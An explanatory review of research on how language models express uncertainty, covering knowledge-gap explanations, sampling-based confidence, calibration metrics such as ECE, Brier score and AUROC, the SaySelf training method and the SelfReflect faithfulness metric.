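# When a language model explains what it does not know: faithfulness and calibration

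## What these explanations are and how they are tested

A large language model (LLM) writes equally fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. One remedy is a knowledge-gap explanation, a short text in which the model identifies which fact it is unsure about and why. Researchers train or prompt models to write these explanations, usually using disagreements among many answers to the same question. They then test whether the explanation matches the model's actual uncertainty and whether it makes the model's confidence a better predictor of correctness.

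Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. It answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times. An ordinary user would see only one of these answers and not know that they vary. The model could express this uncertainty as a score ("Canberra, 70%"), as a hedge ("It's probably Canberra") or as a knowledge-gap explanation ("I am unsure whether it is Canberra or Sydney").

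The hedge is the least precise of these. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adapts a conversion table from research on how people read such words, in which "likely" covers confidence from 55% to 70%, "quite likely" from 70% to 80%, and "very likely" from 80% to 90%. In an example about the main city of France, *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) hedges a 75% answer with "I'm very sure", which is stronger than that table would allow. A score avoids this imprecision but gives the user nothing to look up, whereas an explanation names a rival answer that the user can check.

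An explanation can also identify why a model's answers differ, beyond listing the competing answers. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) asked a model about the energy changes in a battery-operated flashlight. Five of its ten answers began with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The researchers gave the answers to a second model, which attributed the disagreement to one missing fact, that a battery stores chemical energy.

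### Where the 70% comes from

A model builds its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the answer hardly changes from run to run. Under sampling it draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and the same question can end in Canberra on one run and Sydney on the next. The answer distribution is the range of answers that come out this way, with how often each one appears. Nan and colleagues estimate it by counting:

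P(answer) = (samples that give this answer) / (all samples)

Canberra's share is 0.7 and Sydney's is 0.3. The self-consistency score is the chosen answer's share, so it is 0.7 for Canberra.

Researchers in this area first used repeated sampling to improve answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models reason through each problem 40 times and took the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They also found that the share of samples giving the majority answer correlated closely with accuracy, and suggested using low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

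The score is imprecise because it comes from only ten samples. A model that answers Canberra 70% of the time in the long run will give that answer five to nine times in about 92% of such tests. The score also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. Eikema and colleagues sample without sharpening, to stay close to the model's native probabilities, while other groups use a temperature of 0.5. If the choice between Canberra and Sydney came down to a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would turn a 70–30 split into roughly 84–16, making the same model appear considerably more confident.

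Free-text answers are harder to compare, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, in the ACT" have to count as the same answer. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 extra answers per question and had an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) mark which of them contradicted the original. On 100 examples, scores based on the judge's labels correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels, so using an LLM judge seems fairly reliable for short factual answers.

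"Unsure" therefore has a narrow meaning here. Kirchhof and colleagues write that they use such human-sounding words only for brevity, and mean the answers an LLM could give over repeated sampling. A model's uncertainty could be defined differently, for instance from its internal activations, and Yona and colleagues allow for that.

### Confidence in words, before explanations

Earlier work on calibration mostly measured a model's confidence by its token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, objected that these probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing can have a low probability even when the model makes the same claim every time. So they trained GPT-3 to write a confidence such as "61%" or "medium" after each answer to an arithmetic question.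 The training label was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type.

The model learned to state its confidence from addition and subtraction questions alone. Lin and colleagues tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The mean squared error of its stated confidence was 22.0%, compared with 37.4% for token probabilities and 34.1% for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, token probabilities had the lower error, at 10.4% compared with 15.5% for stated confidence.

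Two months later Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then measured P(True), the probability the models gave to that answer being true. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know", from the question alone. Models judged an answer more accurately when they were first shown many of their own samples for the same question, a finding that matters a lot for later work. Neither group had a model state what it was unsure about.

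### Faithful to the model, calibrated to the world

An explanation or score is faithful if it is true to the model's own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues turn this into a formula, which for an answer with a single claim is

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim from its wording alone, and confidence is measured by how much the model's samples agree. An unhedged "Canberra" from the model in the example has decisiveness 1 and confidence 0.7, so its faithfulness is 0.7. "Canberra, 70%" scores 1. "Sydney, though I'd put that at only 30%" also scores 1, even though Sydney is wrong, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

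Calibration also depends on whether the model's answers are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, nobody can tell from one question whether 70% was the calibrated confidence, whereas a researcher with enough samples can judge the faithfulness of a single answer. Kadavath and colleagues similarly distinguish questions about the world (is this answer correct?) from questions about the model (can it answer this?). They add that the two are hard to separate in practice, because a model that predicts its own success may only have learned which questions are hard in general.

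A model can be faithful or calibrated without being both. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten, stating that answer without hedging is perfectly faithful, because there is no disagreement to report. But a model with many such errors is badly calibrated, because much of what it states with full confidence is false. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. More crudely, a model that gets 60% of its answers right and attaches "60%" to every one is calibrated overall, but it gives the same number to a question it answers ten different ways and to one it always answers the same way.

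A knowledge-gap explanation can also be unfaithful by misstating the gap. In the example, "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra, but it could be Melbourne" gives the right confidence but the wrong alternative, since none of the sampled answers was Melbourne. Yona's formula would still give the claim about Canberra full marks, so testing explanations requires more than testing the stated confidence.

### Measuring the score

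Researchers mostly use three measures to evaluate the confidence number itself, and they reward different things. For example, a model might give 90% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 60% to another five, two of which are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

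ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For the ten answers that is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Lower is better.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01, and the wrong one adds 0.81. Each right answer at 60% adds 0.16, and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Again, lower is better.

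AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

Now change only the stated confidence and leave the answers alone:

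| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for the first five, 60% for the rest | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the first five, 40% for the rest | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Perfect calibration in the second row does not improve AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence. The third row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence scores are useless for telling good answers from bad. The Brier score reflects both poor calibration and poor ranking, but even a perfectly calibrated model will not normally reach zero. A claim that a method "improves confidence" needs to be supported by at least two of these metrics.

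Definitions also vary between papers. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines ECE without bins, as the average distance between each answer's confidence and its outcome. That formula gives 0.39 for the first row of the table and 0.40 for the second, so the perfectly calibrated model scores slightly worse. These figures are not comparable with ordinary ECE values.

Published comparisons of agreement with plainly stated confidence have reached opposite results. Nan and colleagues found that agreement did better on every measure. For Llama3-8B on grade-school maths, for instance, agreement had an AUROC of 0.891 and a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.636 and 0.182 for stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the reverse on trivia questions with two newer models. Stated confidence had an AUROC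 of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement.

Part of the difference may be that Meyer and colleagues drew just three extra samples, so their agreement score could take only four values. They also tested each model on only 99 questions, and each model made fewer than ten errors. They had to correct the answer key by hand, which raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Without that correction, right answers that the key marked wrong would have looked like overconfidence.

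### Errors that every sample repeats

Disagreement among samples can only reveal an error that the model makes some of the time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors from consistent ones in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D on the next, under identical instructions. A model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it on every run. Their method measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, and is meant to detect only arbitrary errors.

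In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well the spread of meanings across samples separates right from wrong answers. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all give the same wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This drop is close to inevitable, because self-consistent errors have the highest possible agreement by definition and a correct answer can at best tie with them.

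Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. This is worrying because it means sampling misses a larger share of the errors in larger models.

Meyer and colleagues saw the same thing in newer models, where all three extra samples agreed with four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement among three samples is a weak test, though, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all three about half the time. It would repeat it in fifteen out of fifteen less than 4% of the time.

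The samples from the model that always answers Sydney contain no disagreement to describe, so even a faithful explanation drawn from them cannot reveal the error. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as correct answers during training or a second model. A second model looks promising in Tan's data, where Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

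### Three views

Xu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on summaries of where its own answers disagree can teach it to name its gaps without more sampling when it answers. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation has to start from actual samples, which the model then summarises. *Rewarding Doubt* proposes calibrating a model by training its confidence score directly, with a reward that is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right.

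## The view that a model can be trained to name its own gaps

Sampling a model many times for every question takes a lot of computation. Xu and colleagues, who presented SaySelf at EMNLP 2024 (a conference on language processing), do this repeated sampling only before training. A second model describes where the sampled answers disagree, and the original model learns to write such descriptions itself. If the training works, the model gives the user a single answer with a confidence score and an explanation of its knowledge gaps.

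Xu and colleagues argue that earlier methods were badly calibrated, too coarse or too slow. Asking a model for a score gives unreliable numbers, and measuring agreement among many samples makes the user wait. In training, Lin and colleagues gave every question of one type the same label, although some are harder than others. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, trains a model to add only "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answer. Xu and colleagues expect a model's explanations of its gaps to show readers what to check, and suggest that these explanations could also lead the model to call a search tool or ask a clarifying question.

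One reason to base the explanations on the model's own samples is that a person's account of a question may have little to do with why a particular model gets it wrong. Earlier researchers mostly trained models on explanations written by people. A chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer) comes from the model, but it mainly supports the answer and doesn't cover the sources of uncertainty.

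Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would know the answer. So a model plausibly has some information about its own reliability before anyone samples an answer from it. SaySelf also requires the model to identify the fact it is missing.

### Building the training data

The questions come from HotpotQA and typically take more than one fact to answer, such as which town a building is in and when that town began. Xu and colleagues took 90,000 of them and had the model answer each one 100 times, with its reasoning. A hundred samples give a much steadier estimate than the ten in the Canberra example. If the model gives a particular answer 70% of the time in the long run, that answer's share would fall between 61% and 79% in about 96% of sets of 100 samples.

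They sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which would flatten a 70–30 choice between two tokens to about 67–33, and this effect can build up over a long chain of reasoning. The model's answers therefore probably vary more in the training data than in ordinary use.

The next step is to group the answers. A separate model called Instructor converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how similar two texts are, and answers with a similarity of at least 0.9 go into the same cluster. The researchers pick one answer at random to represent each cluster and check whether it contains HotpotQA's official answer. A right answer becomes the one the model will learn to give, and the size of its cluster sets the confidence label:

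c = round(10 × S / 100)

where S is the number of answers in the cluster. A right answer from a cluster of 70 gets a confidence of 7 out of 10. Xu and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 10, but by this formula a cluster of four answers or fewer gets 0.

Clustering whole texts is riskier than comparing final answers, because two chains of reasoning can be worded almost identically but name different cities. Xu and colleagues checked for this by measuring the similarity within clusters, which averaged 0.94, and by reading three clusters by hand. Between 58% and 80% of the answers in each were exact matches, and most of the rest differed only in wording. This suggests that the clusters seldom mix different answers, but differences in phrasing could still split the same answer across clusters. If the 70 Canberra answers fell into one cluster of 40 and another of 30, the label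 would be 4 or 3. The researchers do not explain how they handle two clusters that both contain the right answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes the explanation. It receives the question, one answer from each cluster, and each cluster's share of the samples. Xu and colleagues instruct it to explain in one to three sentences why the model is uncertain, writing in the first person as if it were that model.

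The prompt includes an example for GPT-4 to imitate. The question asks which actor is married to the actress who starred in the film *Sky High*. The answer marked as correct, which identifies the actress as Kelly Preston, makes up 6% of the samples, while 33% name Kristen Bell and 17% name Kelly Clarkson. The example explanation expresses uncertainty about who the actress is, gives "a high probability" to Bell and "some probability" to Clarkson, and also mentions confusion between voice acting and on-screen roles. It identifies the gap as the intermediate fact of who the actress is, which a list of possible husbands would not have revealed.

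### Training in two stages

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the finished examples. Xu and colleagues maximise the sum, over all examples, of three log probabilities:

log P(answer | question) + log P(explanation | question, answer) + log P(confidence | question, answer, explanation)

The model therefore writes its answer first, then the explanation, and the score last. This order allows the explanation to influence the score.

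After this stage the scores were too much alike, and tended to be too low for right answers and too high for wrong ones. Xu and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and an algorithm called PPO makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward for each response is

R = 1 − 2(I − c)²

where I is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 1 − 2 × 0.2² = 0.92 and a wrong one earns 1 − 2 × 0.8² = −0.28.

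This is the Brier score turned upside down and rescaled, and it rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward works out to

1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(c − p)²

which is highest when c equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.58 on average, stating 0.8 earns 0.56, and claiming certainty earns 0.40. Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward of +c for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. Its average is (2p − 1)c, so the best policy is full confidence whenever p is above one half and none whenever it is below. With that reward, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.51, against 0.72 with the squared one.

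In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Xu and colleagues give a different formula that squares the whole reward, so an answer with a confidence of 8 out of 10 earns 0.64 whether it is right or wrong. A model trained on that formula would earn the most by claiming full confidence every time. The October version has the formula above, yet its results for SaySelf are identical to those in May. The formula in the first version is most likely a misprint, but it isn't possible to tell from the paper alone which reward produced the results.

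Reinforcement learning accounts for much of SaySelf's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the six test sets, AUROC was 0.60 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 0.67 after reinforcement learning was added, while ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.34. The reward depends only on the answer and the confidence score, so reinforcement learning does not directly grade the explanation.

### The Howard Centre

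Xu and colleagues illustrate the trained model with a question that depends on which town the Howard Centre, an English shopping centre, is in and when that town was founded. In its explanation, the model treated Letchworth as likely, Welwyn Garden City as less likely and Cambridge as improbable, and gave their founding years as 1903, 1920 and 1841 respectively. The researchers then drew 100 samples from the model and clustered them to compare the explanation with the answers the model actually gives.

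The Howard Centre is in Welwyn Garden City, which dates from 1920, so the explanation gives the wrong town as more likely. It can still be faithful if most of the model's samples also pointed to Letchworth. It is useful too, because a reader who looks up the location will find the right year within a minute.

The question in the paper's other example is which company Lorenzo Fertitta's co-founder at Zuffa, the former owner of the Ultimate Fighting Championship, now runs. The model's explanation expresses uncertainty about who the co-founder was and favours Dana White over Frank Fertitta III. The co-founder was Frank Fertitta, so the model again favours the wrong person but identifies the fact worth checking.

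The two examples are encouraging, but Xu and colleagues chose them by hand and do not say whether the two questions were among the 90,000 in the training data. If they were, the model could be repeating what GPT-4 had written about them.

### Results on two small models

The main experiments use Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about 7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues repeated some of them on Llama 3 8B, from 2024. Both are small and far weaker than the models most people use today. Tan and colleagues found that errors which vary between samples become rarer as models grow, so this kind of training would have less disagreement between samples to learn from in a larger model.

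Training used only HotpotQA. The tests added five other sets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FEVER, which asks whether claims are true according to Wikipedia. The researchers compared SaySelf with six other methods:

- asking the model for a score from 1 to 10 (direct prompting)
- measuring agreement among samples (self-consistency)
- asking the model whether its answer is correct
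- R-Tuning
- training the model to state its self-consistency score
- training it to state the average accuracy of a group of similar questions, as Lin and colleagues did

These are the averages over all six test sets for Mistral-7B:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.53 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Self-consistency | 0.45 | 0.55 | 56% |
| Asking whether the answer is correct | 0.46 | 0.57 | 50% |
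| R-Tuning | 0.44 | 0.57 | 49% |
| Training on self-consistency scores | 0.41 | 0.53 | 49% |
| Training on group accuracy | 0.44 | 0.50 | 56% |
| SaySelf | 0.34 | 0.67 | 58% |

SaySelf had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on all six sets, including the five it had not trained on. The AUROC result is more convincing. On HotpotQA, SaySelf's ECE was only slightly lower than that of training on group accuracy (0.356 against 0.360), but its AUROC was 0.72 against 0.66 for the best other method. On HaluEval, a test of made-up facts, the AUROC gap grew to 0.73 against 0.58. The paper uses its own formula for ECE, so its ECE values are only comparable with each other.

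The ECE and accuracy results for Llama 3 8B cover three of the sets. SaySelf again had the lowest ECE on each, for instance 0.24 on HaluEval, where the best alternative had 0.30. It was less accurate than direct prompting on HotpotQA, with 43% of answers correct against 48%.

Some of the baseline figures look odd. Direct prompting and self-consistency both use the untrained model, and differ mainly in that self-consistency takes a majority vote over many answers. On HotpotQA, self-consistency doubled Mistral's accuracy, from 16% to 33%, but cut Llama's from 48% to 35%. Voting could plausibly help or hurt a little, but swings this large in opposite directions suggest that the prompts or settings also mattered. Accuracy affects calibration, so some of SaySelf's advantage over these baselines may come from their setup.

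An outside group, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), has since retrained SaySelf on newer models and compared it, in *ConfTuner*, with their own method, which trains only the confidence score. They used standard ten-bin ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, ECE was 0.48 before training, 0.34 with SaySelf and 0.04 with ConfTuner. For the same model, SaySelf increased ECE on grade-school maths and on the trivia set TriviaQA, and average AUROC over five datasets stayed at 0.59. SaySelf reduced ECE on HotpotQA by 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.12 for Ministral-8B, but it raised average AUROC noticeably only for Ministral.

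This result is weaker than the original, but the comparison puts SaySelf at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues reused the dataset that Xu and colleagues had released, although SaySelf's data is supposed to be specific to each model. A dataset built from Mistral-7B's samples, for example, describes what Mistral-7B is unsure about, and Llama or Qwen may be unsure about other things. Building a new dataset for each model would have meant another nine million samples, whereas ConfTuner needs 2,000 answers. Needing this much sampling is itself a drawback of SaySelf, since every new model needs its own data.

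### Questions that have no answer

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the score falls when a question cannot be answered. They used SQuADRUN, a reading-comprehension set that mixes answerable questions with similar-looking ones that the accompanying passage does not answer. SaySelf's average confidence was 0.50 on the unanswerable questions and 0.74 on the answerable ones. This gap of 0.24 was almost twice that of the next best method, which asked the model whether its answer was correct. That method gave 0.87 on the unanswerable questions and 1.00 on the answerable ones. The two baselines that trained the model to state self-consistency scores or group accuracy had almost no gap.

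The test shows that SaySelf's training carries over somewhat to questions unlike those in its data, but a confidence of 0.50 is still far too high for a question with no right answer. The gap also depends partly on how high a method's scores are in general. Self-consistency's scores of 0.23 and 0.36 are closer together, but the drop is 35%, against 33% for SaySelf. The researchers report only average scores, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations correctly describe these questions as unanswerable.

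### Gaps in the training data

The biggest problem with SaySelf's data is that it omits the questions about which the model knows least. Xu and colleagues drop a question if none of its clusters has a right answer as its representative. They say they do this to avoid training the model on incorrect examples. That is sensible for the answers, since fine-tuning on wrong answers would teach the model to give them, but it also removes the questions where the model most needs to learn to describe its gaps.

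Suppose a model gives a dozen different wrong names when asked who designed a certain bridge. Its samples reveal a large gap, and GPT-4 could easily describe it, but the question never enters the training set. A question to which the model gives the same wrong answer a hundred times is also excluded, although sampling could not have revealed that gap anyway. The training set contains only questions for which at least one sample is correct. The model therefore learns to write "I'm unsure whether it's X or Y" where one of the two is right, and gets no examples of "I don't know this at all".

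Xu and colleagues do not report how many questions they dropped. The number could be large, because the untrained Mistral-7B got only 33% of HotpotQA right with repeated sampling. But a hundred samples at a high temperature will often include a right answer even when the majority answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time, a hundred samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once.

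In *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had a model generate questions that have no definite answer, along with suitable responses, and select the best of them. They then fine-tuned the model on that selection to explain why such questions are unanswerable. No one can answer these questions, whereas the ones missing from SaySelf are only unknown to the model, so the method would need adapting. Still, it shows that a model can be trained on explanations that have no right answer to go with them.

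The remaining examples have another bias, because every explanation in the supervised stage follows a right answer. On HotpotQA, the trained model is right only 36% of the time, so most of its explanations there accompany wrong answers. Its fine-tuning data has no examples of this. Reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own wrong answers, but the reward does not depend on the explanation's content.

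Fine-tuning also changes the model, so the training data's description of its uncertainty can become outdated. In the *Sky High* example, training pushes the model both towards the answer Kelly Preston, which it gave in 6% of samples, and towards an explanation that favours Kristen Bell. If the model learns that the actress is Preston, the explanation no longer describes its answers.

The prompt given to GPT-4 raises a separate concern because it lists the right answer under its own heading, apart from the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tell GPT-4 not to comment on which answers are right, since the model "doesn't have access to the ground truth", and their *Sky High* example favours the more frequent wrong answer over the right one. So they clearly wanted explanations that follow the samples. But GPT-4 could still describe the right answer a little more favourably without calling it right,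 and they report no test for this. Removing the headings would be a simple precaution, because GPT-4 only needs to see how the answers differ.

The example that GPT-4 gets as its template for tens of thousands of explanations is also questionable as a model of faithful writing. It describes Bell's 33% share as "a high probability", which most readers would take to mean well over half. Its remark about confusing voice acting with on-screen roles is a guess at a cause. The Bell answer credits her with voicing a character, but nothing in the samples indicates that this is why the model named her.

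Xu and colleagues also tell GPT-4 never to mention "my responses" or the existence of several answers, because the trained model will have only one answer available when it writes its explanation. If it referred to other samples, it would be describing text it had not been given. But the rule also hides where the explanation came from. The reader gets a first-person account that sounds like introspection but imitates text that GPT-4, a stronger model, wrote by comparing up to a hundred answers.

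The rule did not fully work either. In the Zuffa example, the trained model refers to Frank Fertitta III as a co-founder "in a response with lower confidence". The model was given no such response and seems to have copied the phrasing from its training data. The phrase may match its answer distribution anyway, since one of the two clusters did name Fertitta. Still, the example shows that a model can learn how these explanations sound, which makes them harder to judge by reading. GPT-4, the LLM judge, rated SaySelf's explanations the most faithful on five of the six test sets, but that result is only as reliable as GPT-4's judgment.

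Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may be unfaithful, because they come from differences between chains of thought, and researchers disagree about whether a chain of thought reflects how a model actually reaches its answer. They reply that the explanations improve calibration, but an explanation could do that without accurately describing the model's uncertainty.

### Later work

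Researchers have adopted SaySelf's method for training confidence scores more than its method for training explanations. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on confidence labels based on agreement among a model's own sampled answers, similar to SaySelf's labels. It reports that the models became better calibrated and also began to check their own reasoning without being trained to.

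*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a reason to do supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as SaySelf does. Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for the scores it produces. If a model outputs "90%" nearly every time, it rarely outputs "40%" and so cannot learn that the lower score would sometimes earn more. The paper's proposed method, CalibSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning to change the model's habitual scores before reinforcement learning starts. SaySelf's first stage may not do this well enough, since its scores were too similar.

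Other methods change how the score relates to the answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* lists two of them. ADVICE (2025) attributes overconfidence partly to scores that depend too little on the answer the model has just given, and ORCE (2026) optimises the answer and the confidence separately. *Rewarding Doubt*, like ConfTuner, trains the score with a proper scoring rule, a formula that, like SaySelf's reward, gives the highest reward for an honest score.

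## The view that a faithful explanation must be built from sampled answers

SaySelf uses sampled answers to build its training data, but the trained model writes its explanations without seeing any. Kirchhof and colleagues doubt that current models can describe their own answer distributions this way. They tested 20 models and found that a model asked to summarise the answers it might give often listed possibilities that it rarely or never gave when sampled. The summaries improved when the researchers first sampled ten or twenty answers and put them in the prompt, a method called sample and summarise.

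Neither of the models that Xu and colleagues trained was among the 20, so this challenges SaySelf only indirectly. The Apple group doesn't regard the need for sampling as permanent. They would prefer a model that could do without it, and they developed a metric, also called SelfReflect, to let others measure progress towards one. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The metric compares a whole text with a whole answer distribution. Xu and colleagues used an LLM judge for this comparison, but Kirchhof's group thinks LLM judges are too crude for it.

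### What an ideal summary contains

Suppose a coin lands heads 35 times in 50 flips. That count is all anyone needs from the record to predict the next flip, because the order of the flips adds no useful information. Statisticians call such a count predictively sufficient.

Kirchhof and colleagues apply this idea to text. Let A₁ to A₅₀ be sampled answers to a question, S a summary of them, and B one more answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if

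I(A₁…A₅₀ ; B) = I(S ; B)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In other words, a reader of the summary can predict the model's next answer as well as someone who has read all 50 samples. The researchers prove that this is equivalent to

p(B | A₁…A₅₀) = p(B | S)

A summary can fall short of this in several ways. Suppose a model usually gives Paris as the capital of France but sometimes Marseille or Toulouse. The summary "The capital of France is Paris" leaves out the other two cities. Saying that Orléans was once the capital adds a detail that appears in none of the samples. A summary that names all three cities but ranks Toulouse first gets the likelihoods wrong. The definition doesn't depend on whether Paris is the capital.

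The definition is impractical to test directly because the number of possible answers is astronomical. The researchers therefore prove that comparing predictions of single words is enough. They blank out one word of a fresh answer and predict it from the remaining words, once with the samples as background and once with the summary. The summary is ideal if and only if the two predictions match for every word of every possible answer.

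The proof turns one answer into another a word at a time. "The capital is Canberra" becomes "The capital is Sydney" in one step, and longer answers take more. At each step, the ratio between the probabilities of the old sentence and the new one depends only on the prediction for the word that changed. If all those predictions are the same with both backgrounds, so is the ratio between any two answers. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the two distributions are then identical. The proof needs every answer to have a probability above zero, which is a reasonable assumption for language models.

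### Predicting a missing word

The metric turns this result into a procedure:

1. Sample 50 answers to the question at a temperature of 1, as the reference.
2. Sample 50 more and take one, such as "The capital is Canberra". Blank out a word: "The capital is _".
3. Show a second model the question, the summary and the sentence with the gap, and record the probability it gives to each possible word.
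4. Do the same with the 50 reference answers in place of the summary.
5. Measure the distance between the two predictions.

The researchers repeat this for every word of every fresh answer, except words such as "the" and "is", and average the distances over 1,000 questions from each dataset. The second model, which they call a judge, only fills in gaps and gives no scores. Qwen 2.5 7B, a fairly small model, fills them in almost as well as a model ten times its size.

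The distance is half the sum of the differences in probability:

distance = ½ × Σ |p(word | summary) − p(word | samples)|

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no word in common. For the model that answers Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30%, an ideal gap-filling model would predict 0.7 and 0.3 from the samples. Four possible summaries would then score as follows:

| Summary | Prediction from the summary | Distance |
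|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" | Canberra 1.0 | 0.3 |
| "It's either Canberra or Sydney" | Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.5 | 0.2 |
| "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra, but it could be Sydney" | Canberra 0.7, Sydney 0.3 | 0 |
| "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra, but it could be Melbourne" | Canberra 0.7, Melbourne 0.3 | 0.3 |

The formula of Yona and colleagues could not detect the case in the last row, where the invented rival answer makes the summary as bad as one with no hedge.

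Real scores fall in a much narrower range. Most of the blanked-out words, such as "capital", are easy to predict from either background, so they dilute the average. The researchers also flatten the predictions with a temperature of 5 to give synonyms some weight. This alone would turn a 70–30 choice between two words into about 54–46. They found that flattening made the metric better at distinguishing summaries, because the gap-filling model otherwise puts nearly all its probability on one word.

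A worked example from the paper gives a feel for the scale. The question is who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. Of seven sampled answers, four name Wilhelm Röntgen (correct), two name Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman, and one names Henri Becquerel. Kirchhof and colleagues multiply the scores by 1,000, and lower is better:

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Becquerel most likely, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Röntgen | 92 |
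| Röntgen most likely, but possibly Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |

Naming the rivals improves the score by 18 points, but putting them in the wrong order loses 8 of those. Mentioning the X-rays improves it by another 6, although this hardly helps a reader who wants to know which name to check. Even the best summary scores far from zero, partly because it leaves out the Zeeman effect, which one sample mentions, and partly because the predictions of names are noisy. A difference of a few points between two methods can therefore be meaningful, but a single score isn't.

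### GPT-4's marks for SaySelf

Xu and colleagues had checked faithfulness more simply. They sampled and clustered each model's answers, as they had for the training data, and GPT-4 scored the explanation out of 10 for how well it accounted for the disagreement among the answers. When a method produced no explanation, they instructed the model to give reasons for its confidence. They evaluated explanations for 100 questions from each test set, giving priority to those with more than one cluster.

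| Test set | SaySelf | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| StrategyQA | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| FEVER | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| HaluEval | 8.5 | 8.0 |
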